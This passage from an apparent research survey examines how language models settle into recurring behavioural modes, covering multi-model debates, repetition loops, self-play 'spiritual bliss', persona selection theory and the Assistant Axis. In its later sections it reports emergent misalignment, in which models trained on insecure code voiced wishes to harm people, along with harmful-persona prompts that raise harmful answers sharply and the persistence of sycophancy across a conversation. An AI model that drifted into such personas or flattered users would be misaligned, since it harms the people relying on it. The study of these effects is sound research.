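S_basin(A) = 1 + [W(B) + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²] / W(A)

for the nearest model B. If two models had identical clouds of endpoints, with the same centre and the same spread, each would score 2. A high score can mean that the nearest model is far away, but it can also mean that the nearest model's endpoints are widely scattered. For Nemotron, a score of 1.50 implies that the squared distance between its centre and its neighbour's is at most half of its own spread.

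The regions could still be separate, because groups of points in 384 dimensions can be easy to tell apart even when their centres are fairly close. But the evidence for separate regions has to come from the plotted trajectories and the differences in behaviour described below. A more direct test would be to hide the model's name and see how often one could identify the model from its final response on a new topic.

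### How much does a partner change a model?

When two different models debated, their endpoints usually moved closer together. Ko and Geiping measure this as *contraction*. Write s_A for where A ends in self-play on a given topic and m_A for where it ends when debating B:

C = 1 − ‖m_A − m_B‖ / ‖s_A − s_B‖

A value of 0 means the two models end as far apart as they do in self-play, and a value of 1 means they end at the same point. The average over 17 listed pairings was 23.6%. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest contraction, at 68.0%, while Grok and Gemini Flash ended very slightly farther apart than in self-play, at −1.3%.

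Contraction shows that partners affect each other, but some of the effect may have little to do with either model's habits. The last two responses in a mixed debate come from the same conversation, so they probably address the same point, whereas the two self-play endpoints come from separate conversations. Subtracting the topic average does not remove this similarity, because one debate on a policy may end up being about its cost, and then both sides will be talking about cost.

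Contraction also cannot show which model moved. For that, Ko and Geiping draw a line from A's self-play endpoint to B's and measure how far along it A has travelled. They call this the *partnerward pull*:

α_A|B = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

The dot product measures the part of A's movement that points towards B. A pull of 0 means A has not moved towards its partner's usual endpoint, 1 means it has gone the whole way, and a negative value means it has moved away. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.266, so it covered about a quarter of the distance. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.665, ahead of Nemotron at 0.588 and Gemini Flash at 0.540. But GPT-4.1 nano appears in only one of the 17 pairings, with GPT-4o mini, so its high pull may be specific to that partner.

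Chance also biases the pull upwards. Suppose Haiku's self-play debate on one topic happened to end unusually far from Haiku's normal region. Its next debate on that topic would probably end closer to normal, whoever the partner was. That would usually also be closer to the partner, so the formula would count the change as pull. Models whose endings vary more from run to run will therefore look more malleable than they are. Running each self-play debate twice and calculating the "pull" between the two runs would provide a baseline to subtract.

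The models moved mostly sideways rather than towards their partners. Ko and Geiping also measured this sideways movement, as each model's distance from the line between the two self-play endpoints divided by that line's length. The averages ranged from 0.734 for Haiku to 0.888 for Grok, so even the smallest was larger than the largest pull towards a partner. Chance again explains part of this, because a random difference between two runs in 384 dimensions points almost entirely sideways. Still, a mixed debate is evidently not a simple average of the two models' habits.

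### Some models have more influence than others

Subtracting one pull from the other gives what Ko and Geiping call *dominance*:

Δ(A over B) = α_B|A − α_A|B

The dominance of A over B is positive when B moves towards A more than A moves towards B. The paper describes influence as strongly dependent on the pair, but the published figures also fit a simple ranking. Without GPT-4.1 nano, the other six models form 15 different pairs and can be ordered so that each dominates every model below it. Each cell gives the dominance of the model on the left over the model at the top.

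| | Qwen | GPT-4o mini | Gemini Flash | Grok | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Haiku** | 0.042 | 0.507 | 0.484 | 0.263 | 0.538 |
| **Qwen** | | 0.206 | 0.396 | 0.227 and 0.264 | 0.280 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | | | 0.245 | 0.083 | 0.251 |
| **Gemini Flash** | | | | 0.332 | 0.157 |
| **Grok** | | | | | 0.035 |

Qwen and Grok appear twice in the list of pairings, with similar results. If a coin toss decided the winner of each pair, there would be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes, and only 6! = 720, or about 2%, would fit a ranking of the models. The size of the effect depends on the pair, but its direction seems to depend largely on a general property of each model.

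That property might be influence or consistency. Because of the bias in the pull, a model whose endings vary little will seem to dominate one whose endings vary a lot, which would also produce a tidy ranking. We can't separate the two explanations using the geometry, so we have to look at what the models wrote.

### What the regions correspond to

A separate language model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored every turn from 0 to 1 on eight conversational traits, including agreement, flattery and *meta-commentary* (talking about the conversation itself). In self-play, Haiku averaged 0.331 on meta-commentary, well above Qwen's 0.116. Grok was the most argumentative model, with the lowest score for agreement (0.123) and the highest for rebuttals (0.186). Nemotron scored high on both intensity (0.843) and agreement (0.837), even though its two copies had instructions to take opposite sides.

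Haiku's result came from an experiment that assigned a topic and opposing roles, but it matches what Anthropic found in open-ended self-play, which assigned neither. In Anthropic's experiment, copies of Haiku 4.5 made the conversation itself their main subject in 50% of cases, and no other Claude model had that focus. Finding the same habit in both set-ups is some of the best evidence in this area that a mode can come from the model rather than from a particular prompt.

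The traits also spread between models. Ko and Geiping compared each model's scores in mixed debates with its scores in self-play. Models' meta-commentary rose most when they debated Haiku, and their flattery rose most when they debated Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen. Neither consistency nor a shared subject easily explains why a model's score would rise on its opponent's characteristic trait, so this supports real influence. It does not show that the model has adopted a new mode, because replying to remarks about the conversation requires talking about it.

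After each turn, the models also answered a questionnaire about their own position, on a scale from 1 to 5. These answers followed a different pattern from the embeddings. In mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen drifted towards neutrality in either role, though GPT sometimes became more supportive when assigned to oppose. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. When nobody assigned sides, two copies of the same model settled at a level typical of that model rather than pushing each other to extremes. Grok was more supportive, and Haiku was below the midpoint.

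The Grok agents that supported the topic and those that opposed it ended up close together in the embedding space, though they still disagreed. Agents can therefore share a region without sharing a view, perhaps because they argue in the same manner, with similar phrasing and structure. An operator who cares about what an agent does should be cautious about treating such a region as a behavioural mode.

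### What the controls rule out

Ko and Geiping's neutral-role control rules out the assigned conflict as the cause of the self-play regions, and their repeats of selected debates with new random seeds make a sampling fluke unlikely. A different embedding method produced a similar pattern, so the regions are less likely to be an artefact of one method. The concern about style remains, since any general-purpose embedding is likely to register phrasing.

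The controls provide less evidence about whether the models had settled, because each endpoint is a single response at turn 20. Trajectories that are still separating then might keep moving, and Anthropic's conversations changed character several times within 30 turns. Finding out whether a model stays in its region would require longer debates.

Whether a model returns to its region after a disturbance is still untested, but a small change to the design would test it. After 20 turns of debate between GPT-4o mini and Haiku, an experimenter could replace Haiku with a second copy of GPT-4o mini and let the conversation continue. If the two copies drifted back to GPT-4o mini's usual region, that would be good evidence that the region is an attractor. If they kept discussing the conversation itself, as Haiku does, the text already in the context would be sustaining the behaviour after Haiku had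 been removed.

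## Why does a model that reads its own output start to repeat itself?

Whatever a model writes becomes part of what it reads next. If writing something once makes the model more likely to write it again, a small tendency can grow into a lasting pattern. This feedback occurs in single phrases, in texts that a model rewrites many times, and in whole conversations, though it works somewhat differently in each.

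### Repeated words

People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. In Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it happens about 0.02% of the time. Early language models often repeated sentences this way, especially when the program always picked the most probable token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, looked for the cause by feeding a model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recording how the probability of each token changed.

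One earlier occurrence of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. For example, "oranges" is more probable after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. Further repetitions raised the probability until it levelled off. This *self-reinforcement effect* was stronger for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability than for strings of random words. Always picking the most probable token produces likely sentences, which are the most prone to loop. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports an extreme case in which repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

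The best-understood mechanism behind this copying is the *induction head*. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. One head has already marked each token with the token before it, so C is marked as following B. At the second B, an induction head attends to C because it followed the earlier B, and makes C more probable as the next token. Researchers first traced this circuit in models with two layers. A follow-up by the same group, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), argues that such heads also account for much of large models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. The mechanism in large models is more complicated, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

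Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, switched off parts of a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to recognise patterns such as X H X H after seeing ten examples. Switching off the 3% of heads that behaved most like induction heads cut its recall, the share of real patterns it recognised, by 53 to 77 percentage points across five tasks. Switching off 250 *repetition neurons*, units in the last layers that become more active when the model starts repeating itself, cut recall by 38 to 68 points. Switching off both cut recall by more than 90 points on three of the tasks. Doan and colleagues propose that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons, which enforce it. But if the neurons depended entirely on the heads that were switched off, switching off the neurons as well would do no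 further damage. The extra damage suggests that the heads and neurons also work partly in parallel, or that the 3% did not include every head that matters.

The copying circuit may sustain a loop without having started it. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared two ways the same repeated text can arise in the Pythia family of models. In the first, the model continued the opening of an ordinary sentence and ended up in a loop, which happened for 82% of 16,000 openings. In the second, the prompt already contained the repeated passage twice. The same two attention heads supported copying in both cases, but after an ordinary opening they reached full strength only at the second cycle, when the context contained a repetition to copy.

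*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) separates entering a loop from staying in it. The probability of a long loop is at most the probability of entering one, multiplied by the probability of staying at each further step. Because the probability of staying is multiplied in at every step, a small change in it can make a long loop much more or less likely. A loop with a 99% chance of continuing at each step has about a 13% chance of lasting 200 steps. At 97%, the chance is about 0.2%.

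Recent models still loop. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the smallest of Google's Gemma 4 models looped in seven of eight runs when asked to list the 88 constellations. In one run, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". Small edits to the weights of four Gemma models reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 runs, on prompts and random seeds not used to choose the edits. However, when Lazaridis and colleagues repeated their search for the responsible components on other looping runs, they never arrived at the layer they had originally chosen, and they do not claim to have found a universal loop circuit.

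Unwanted repetition may not have a separate mechanism from appropriate repetition. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) identifies patterns of internal activity that cause endless repetition when researchers amplify them and reduce it when researchers suppress them, but the same patterns are active when repetition is appropriate. Penalising repeated tokens can also prevent repetition that the text needs. Under a strong penalty, one Gemma model writing computer code replaced the standard command "writeln!" with "writable!", which does not exist.

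Harder problems also seem to make models loop more. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested models that write out long chains of reasoning on competition mathematics. All of them looped at low temperatures, and most looped more on harder problems. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes loops in which a model uses a statement as a premise for deriving that same statement, so the argument repeats even though the wording may change.

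### Rewriting the same text

Copying words from the context cannot fully explain a mode, because a mode can last while its wording keeps changing. The paraphrasing experiments of Wang and colleagues show that a model can repeat itself without copying. In each of 15 rounds, the model received only the latest version of the text, yet it kept returning to something close to the version from two rounds earlier.

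Wang and colleagues attribute the repetition to the fact that paraphrasing is reversible. The original is a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase, so the task doesn't force the text to keep changing, and the model's bias toward certain wordings can bring back an earlier version. They measured how hard it was for the model to predict each version from the one before it, and how hard it would be to predict the reverse step. Both became easier over the rounds, and going back became almost as predictable as going forward. Other reversible tasks also produced the two-step cycle. On the scale where 1 means an exact match with the version two rounds earlier, translating a text back and forth scored 0.87 and polishing it scored 0.86.

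The cycle continued when the program switched randomly between four prompts, and when it switched between four models from different developers. A stable pattern is therefore not always a sign of one model's character, since several models can favour the same wordings. The procedure probably helped the texts converge, because the program generated ten candidates per round and kept the most probable. Raising the temperature made the versions differ more, but the cycle persisted.

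Whether a loop settles can depend on its instruction. Tacheny ran two 50-round loops with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both starting from the same sentence about music connecting people across cultures. The first loop's instruction was to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning. Consecutive versions had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. The second loop's instruction was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Consecutive versions mostly had a similarity between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2, and Tacheny's method found no clusters.

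Tacheny's rewriting loop settled in one region, whereas Wang and colleagues' paraphrases alternated between two forms. These results are compatible because Tacheny compared meaning and Wang and colleagues compared spelling, and two phrasings of one thought can differ greatly in spelling but little in meaning. Reversibility may also explain why the negation loop wandered. Negation alone would alternate between a claim and its denial, but the loop also summarised and abstracted, which discards details that the next round cannot recover.

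Tacheny used only one starting sentence and apparently ran each instruction once, and both instructions nearly specify the result. An agent told to do what it wants has no such direction, so something else must determine whether it settles into a pattern and which one.

### Conversations that get stuck

A model can repeat a kind of behaviour during a conversation even when the questions change. Simhi, Barez and colleagues studied three such behaviours in *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026): refusing a request, hallucinating (giving a false answer) and sycophancy (going along with the user's opinion). They used three open models and six datasets, ran 100 conversations for each pairing of a model with a dataset, and recorded whether each reply showed the behaviour.

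They then estimated the probability that the behaviour continues if it was present in the last reply, and the probability that it stays absent if it was absent. If history has no influence, the two add up to 1. Any excess over 1 is how much more likely the behaviour is after a reply that showed it than after one that did not. The average sum was 1.31, a difference of 31 percentage points.

That figure overstates the influence of history. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and a model that refuses one dangerous request will tend to refuse a similar one whatever it did before. They therefore ran a test on Llama-3.1-8B that held the question fixed and varied only what the model had done just before. Adding the published probabilities from that test in the same way gives much smaller sums.

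| Behaviour and dataset | Similar neighbouring questions, three models | Same question, Llama only |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal (SORRY-Bench) | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Refusal (Do-Not-Answer) | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination (Natural Questions) | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination (TriviaQA) | 1.12 | 1.03 |

The columns cover different sets of models and questions, so the differences between them are only a rough guide. History still has an effect in every row, but for refusal most of the apparent stickiness seems to come from the similarity of the questions. Simhi and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 only on sycophancy and hallucination, with similar neighbouring questions, and found sums between 0.99 and 1.40.

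Simhi and colleagues also measured, in the open models, the angle between the average internal activations with and without a behaviour. Stickier behaviours had larger angles, with a correlation of 0.78, which they describe as a geometric trap. But when they shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, most of the stickiness disappeared while the angles stayed about the same, so a large angle is not enough to make a behaviour persist.

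*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that agents also treat their own earlier responses as examples to imitate. The model's attention concentrates on the matching positions in those responses, and a longer context strengthens the effect. The ability to learn from examples in a prompt may therefore also keep an agent repeating what it did first.

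### Amplifying a slight lean

Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* uses feedback to explain the "spiritual bliss" that two copies of Claude Opus 4 reached in Anthropic's self-play test. Alexander compares it to what happened when people had ChatGPT reproduce a photograph hundreds of times, using each copy to make the next. Each copy differed slightly from the last, and everyone in the photograph ended up as a grotesque caricature of a Black person. Alexander suspects that ChatGPT has a slight bias towards adding diversity, which is almost invisible in a single image but accumulated because each copy started from the previous one.

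Alexander proposes, as "just a theory", that Claude's slight inclination to talk about consciousness comes from its character. Training it to be friendly, compassionate and open-minded may have produced something like a hippie. The inclination has no visible effect when a user asks about flatworm genetics, but when two copies talk without a task, each keeps reflecting it back to the other and it builds up.

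A toy model shows how strong the feedback has to be. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let x(t) be the share of turn t that is about some theme, from 0 to 1. Let b be the lean, the amount of the theme that the model adds whatever came before, and let g be the gain, the fraction of the theme that carries over from one turn to the next:

x(t+1) = b + g·x(t)

If g is below 1, x settles at the value that reproduces itself:

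x* = b / (1 − g)

With a lean of b = 0.02 and g = 0.5, the theme settles at 0.04, which few readers would notice. With g = 0.9, it settles at 0.20, a fifth of the conversation. When g is 1 or more, the theme keeps growing until it reaches the ceiling of 1. Starting from 0, it grows by 0.02 per turn at g = 1 and reaches the ceiling after 50 turns. At g = 1.1, it takes 19 turns. A mode can therefore dominate a long conversation even if the lean behind it is barely detectable in a single reply.

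The gain also determines how quickly a run recovers from a disturbance. When g is below 1, the distance from x* is multiplied by g each turn. After five turns, 3% of the disturbance remains if g = 0.5, but 59% remains if g = 0.9. An experimenter who stops too early could wrongly conclude that a slowly recovering run will not return to x*.

Simhi and colleagues' measurements fit the same equation if x is the probability of a behaviour, b is its probability after a reply that lacked it, and g is the sum in the table minus 1. For refusal on SORRY-Bench, b = 0.33 and g = 0.57, so x should settle at about 0.77. The models refused 73% of the time. This gain is well below 1, even though the similar questions inflate it.

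Other studies find feedback that levels off. *Drift No More?* (2025) models how far a model's replies diverge from those of a reference model, with a similar equation that adds random variation and occasional corrections. It finds that the divergence fluctuates around a limited level. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models for yes-or-no verdicts after a series of mostly identical verdicts. The history shifted the answers by about five percentage points, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. Temkit describes this as a pull towards the earlier verdicts, but the plus and minus signs in the published results do not match the paper's formula, so the levelling off is a more reliable finding than the direction of the shift.

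If self-play sometimes pushes a behaviour to its ceiling, either the feedback must be stronger or the lean larger than in these experiments. Stronger feedback is plausible, because the two copies respond to each other rather than to a fixed list of questions. Nobody seems to have measured the gain in self-play.

The toy model also has only one resting point, whereas Kaplanski's loops could start from the same prompt and end in different groups of texts. It also gives every theme the same gain, so the theme with the largest lean always ends up strongest. If gains differ, a theme with a lean of 0.01 and g = 0.95 ends up as strong as one with a lean of 0.02 and g = 0.9.

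Some evidence suggests that where a loop goes and whether it stays there are separate properties. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, repeatedly chose each model's most probable next token while giving it only the last two tokens. In six of seven models from two families trained on the same text, runs most often ended at the newline character. In the Pythia family, a newline led to another newline, but in the GPT-Neo family it usually led to a different token. The effect vanished in four of six models once they were given 16 tokens, so it may have little bearing on agents with long contexts.

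### Rival explanations of spiritual bliss

The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* proposes that conversation itself is the cause, with each exchange increasing some property until it reaches its maximum in the bliss state. The post suggests several candidates for this property, which lead to different predictions.

| What grows | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, leaving less to say | Contradictions become rarer and replies simpler | Opus 4's replies did shrink to emoji and blank space, but copies of Grok kept disagreeing and still ended in one region |
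| Self-reference | The more two copies discuss their own exchange, the closer they come to bliss | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview discussed their exchanges at length and never ended in bliss |
| Confidence | Hedging declines | Uncertainty was Mythos Preview's most common topic |
| Claims nobody can contradict | Statements like "everything is one" replace checkable ones | Fits Opus 4, but copies of GPT-5.2 reportedly ended up designing systems, full of details to dispute |

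None of this evidence comes from an experiment designed to test the predictions. A proper test would count contradictions, hedges and self-references turn by turn and check whether they change before the spiritual language appears.

These properties could grow in any conversation, so if they were the only cause, every model should end in much the same way. A commenter on the post raises this objection, recalling a GPT model whose copies turned to mathematics. The debates run by Ko and Geiping are better evidence, because models that started from the same opening statements moved apart, even with neutral roles. Those debates did not involve bliss, so they count against a purely conversational cause of modes in general but don't settle whether bliss has one.

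A combined explanation is still possible, in which conversation pushes any two models towards agreement and simplicity, while each model's leanings determine what they agree on. This would also explain why the messages shrink to almost nothing, which Alexander's account of why a theme grows does not.

Another possible explanation in the post is that Claude prefers bliss and steers conversations towards it. One commenter takes Claude's warm remarks about the transcripts as strong evidence for this. The reply is that Claude could call a state joyous without steering towards it, and that its measured preferences seem to favour practical work, such as writing a guide to a cheap water filter. A further suggestion is that bliss arises because identical copies lose track of which one is which. If so, pairing Opus 4 with a different model should prevent it, which would be easy to check.

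Testing Alexander's account requires varying the lean and the gain separately. To measure the lean, researchers could count spiritual themes in single replies from many models and check whether ranking the models by that count predicts how their self-play conversations end. To reduce the gain, they could insert messages on unrelated topics, since changing the topic removed most of the stickiness in Simhi and colleagues' conversations.

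Feedback can explain why a run settles, but the activity it settles on depends on the source of the lean, b. A gain of 0.9 multiplies a lean by ten, whether it is towards building software or discussing consciousness. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 went through the same loop in Szeider's experiment and settled on different activities, so the loop must have been amplifying an existing difference between them.

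## How does training give a model its characteristic modes?

If the tendency that feedback amplifies is in the weights, it came from training. If it came from post-training, a developer can change it by changing a reward or some sample dialogues. A tendency from pretraining is probably harder to remove, and other developers' models may share it because they learned from much of the same text.

### Many characters and one default

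Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a model has no default personality until post-training gives it one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this into a theory of how AI assistants behave. To predict what a person will write next, a model needs some representation of that person's beliefs and aims, so it learns in pretraining to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits then explain much of the behaviour users see.

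In a strict version of the theory, post-training works like evidence about who the Assistant is. For two candidate characters A and B, this amounts to Bayes' rule:

P(A | training) / P(B | training) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(training | A) / P(training | B)]

The first ratio on the right comes from pretraining and compares how likely the model is to produce each character in the assistant's role. The second measures how much better A accounts for the responses that post-training teaches.

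The rule helps explain emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. A malicious character is more likely than a competent, helpful one to answer an ordinary request with insecure code, so the training shifts the odds towards the malicious character. If the requests in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, a helpful character is about as likely to write it, so the second ratio stays near 1 and the broad misalignment does not appear.

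The same rule clarifies a dispute about how much pretraining matters. *The void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) argues that developers began with a badly underspecified assistant character, and that models filled it in partly from what people write about language models. A commenter compares this to improvising the part of an alien called a xyzzy. You know its planet's climate and some of its common phrases, but not its favourite video game, so you make one up and build on it.

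Another commenter, evhub, thinks that post-training outweighs whatever pretraining favoured. In evhub's invented example, extra text about dangerous AI shifts the odds between a good and a bad character by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four, and post-training shifts them far more. The reply is that many different characters would behave identically during training. For those characters the second ratio is 1, so post-training leaves the odds from pretraining unchanged, however long it runs.

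This reply seems especially relevant to agents without a task. Marks and colleagues say that nearly all post-training consists of dialogues between a user and the Assistant. Post-training may therefore not determine what the Assistant does when no one has given it a task.

But post-training can also affect behaviour in text very different from the dialogues it uses. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem, which the model prefers, and a plan to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result. Continuing the user's message, the model wrote the side that meant the dice problem 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, the pretrained version of the same model gave the two sides roughly equal probability. The preference must therefore have come from post-training. Few other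 experiments separate the effects of pretraining and post-training so clearly.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. In one case that is hard for it to explain, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Hardly any human character behaves like that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model tried to simulate a coherent character and failed, but a theory is difficult to refute if it can attribute its wrong predictions to failed simulation. They also expect that much longer post-training could teach behaviour that doesn't come from simulating a character, although they did not notice this happening in 2025. nostalgebraist, in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, has the impression that the characters are already becoming less coherent,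 but neither nostalgebraist nor Marks and colleagues have measured this.

Developers also differ in how fully they describe the character. A commenter on *the void* suggests that Claude's character is more coherent because Anthropic trains it to match a detailed written description, which would leave fewer gaps for pretraining to fill.

### Finding the default character inside a model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five prompts per role and 240 questions. After discarding responses that did not express the role, they averaged the activations over the rest. They then did the same for the model answering as itself. The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between the two:

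v = (average activation when answering as itself) − (average activation over the fully played roles)

They also looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. The main one ran from roles like bard and ghost to roles like evaluator and consultant, and it roughly matched the Assistant Axis. The models' default character lay 3% of the full range from the consultant end of this direction, but much nearer the middle of the next nine.

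Lu and colleagues tested whether this structure exists before post-training by running the post-trained Gemma's responses through the pretrained version. The main directions were nearly identical in the two models. Because the post-trained model wrote the responses, this result shows only that the pretrained model can distinguish the characters.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues added the axis to the activations of the pretrained versions of Gemma and a related Llama model while the models continued phrases such as "My job is to". Pushing towards the Assistant end led the models to describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a spiritual or religious purpose. Pretraining therefore seems to supply a helpful, professional type of human character and post-training to add the knowledge of being an AI.

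The axis measures only how much a model resembles an assistant, so GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 could both be at the Assistant end and still behave differently in their free time. Lu and colleagues found finer differences between their three models. Gemma's default was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and educational, and Llama's to strategic and diplomatic. If modes like building and philosophising have a counterpart in the activations, it may be in differences like these.

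### Leaving the default and holding a model to it

Lu and colleagues next tracked the models in conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. Requests for help with code or writing kept the models near the Assistant end. The models drifted away from it when the user worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. They moved furthest after messages that disclosed the user's distress or asked the model to reflect on its own processes, describe what its existence is like or write in a particular voice.

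In self-play, copies of Claude Opus 4 asked each other similar questions about experience. When Lu and colleagues pushed Llama and Gemma far from the Assistant end, both models wrote mystical, poetic prose. Spiritual bliss could therefore be what a model produces when it drifts far from its default. However, Lu and colleagues did not test Claude or self-play, and later Claude models discussed themselves at length without reaching bliss. Researchers could test the idea by measuring, turn by turn, how far an open model is from the Assistant end as it talks to a copy of itself.

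It is less clear whether a model returns to its default character after drifting. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mainly on the latest message. If so, the default character is quite stable, because a request for a checklist should return the model to it immediately. But a message in a therapy-like conversation also reflects the kind of conversation it belongs to, so the message would predict the model's position even if the drift had built up over many turns. To separate these explanations, one would have to keep the last message fixed and vary the earlier ones, as Simhi and colleagues did for refusals.

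Lu and colleagues also held models near their default by force. Their method, *activation capping*, applies this rule at selected layers:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, ⟨h, v⟩ is its position along the axis v, and τ is the lowest position allowed. When the position is above τ, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If v has length 1 and the position is two units below τ, the rule adds 2v to the activation, which brings the position up to τ.

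Lu and colleagues tried this on prompts that assign a harmful persona before asking a harmful question. The three models gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of the questions when asked alone and to 65–89% when the persona was added. Capping Qwen and Llama at roughly the Assistant's average position cut the harmful answers by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. They chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so the benefit could be smaller on new prompts. Post-training evidently makes the Assistant the default, but a persona prompt can still move the model away from it fairly easily.

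### How much of an agent's behaviour comes from its model?

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of how models behave as agents. The researchers collected 345,667 trajectories, or records of single agent runs, from published benchmark results. After filtering and sampling, they analysed 27,803 trajectories from 80 models. They used a language model to label each step by type, such as planning, reasoning or executing, and a dictionary program to count types of words. This gave 318 features per run.

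A run also reflects its task and its *harness*, the software that runs the loop and provides the tools. Zhao and colleagues therefore fitted the following equation to each feature:

feature = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

They subtracted the task and harness effects and calculated how much of the remaining variance lies between models:

ICC = σ²(between models) / [σ²(between models) + σ²(within a model)]

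They kept a feature if it recurred across a model's runs on the same task, the differences between models carried over to other tasks, and its ICC was at least 0.10. Only 79 of the 318 features passed. The highest ICC was 0.49, for use of the word "we", while the share of steps spent planning had an ICC of 0.24. Most of the other features had an ICC close to zero. The ICC is calculated after removing the variation that task and harness explain, so the model's share of all variation is even smaller.

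A share of 0.24 sounds too low for anyone to notice that models have characters, but differences that are hard to see in one run become clear in an average. The reliability of an average over n runs is

n × ICC / [1 + (n − 1) × ICC]

With an ICC of 0.24, the reliability of an average is 0.49 over three runs and 0.90 over thirty. Someone who uses a model every day could therefore recognise its habits reliably, but a description based on three runs would still be unreliable.

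Zhao and colleagues condensed the 79 features into six traits. The names are loose, so the table describes what each one measures.

| Trait | What a high-scoring model does | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Codex |
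| Responsible | Addresses the reader as a partner ("we", "please") | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3.6 27B |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking in an upbeat first person | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | GPT-5.6 |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words like "always" | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.6 |

These traits describe how a model works on tasks someone else chose, which could be unrelated to what it does when left alone. But the 80 models include all six from Szeider's task-free experiment, so the two can be compared. Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which examined themselves in every run, are all more planful, more energetic and less responsible than GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4. The project-builders score lower on planfulness, but a model can also get a low score by planning once and then working through a long batch of commands.

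On any one trait, a split this clean between two groups of three would happen by chance 10% of the time. It happened on three of the six traits, which is suggestive. But the traits may not be independent, and two of the three inward-looking models come from the same developer. Task-free runs with more of the 80 models would show whether working style predicts behaviour without a task.

The traits also change from one generation to the next. Newer models tend to be more planful (the correlation with release date is 0.42), less energetic (−0.53) and less responsible (−0.68). Zhao and colleagues attribute the changes in style to post-training for agent work, which rewards quick execution over chat. That is plausible, but developers also changed their pretraining data over the same period, so we can't tell from release dates how much each change contributed.

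The individual scores may not be reliable. When a human annotator and the labelling model labelled the same 56 steps, they agreed only modestly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on planning was 0.22, so the planful trait may partly measure a way of phrasing things. The published scores also list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with a release date in its name and once without. The two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five traits and by 3.0 on the absolutist trait. If both refer to the same weights, as the names suggest, a profile can vary this much for reasons other than the model.

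### Asking the model

A model's description of itself is a poor guide to its traits. Zhao and colleagues compared their trait measurements with the models' own answers to a Big Five questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure five broad dimensions of personality. How energetic a model was correlated only 0.07 with its self-rated extraversion, and how planful it was correlated only 0.12 with its self-rated conscientiousness. For people, the correlation between self-description and matching behaviour is around 0.30.

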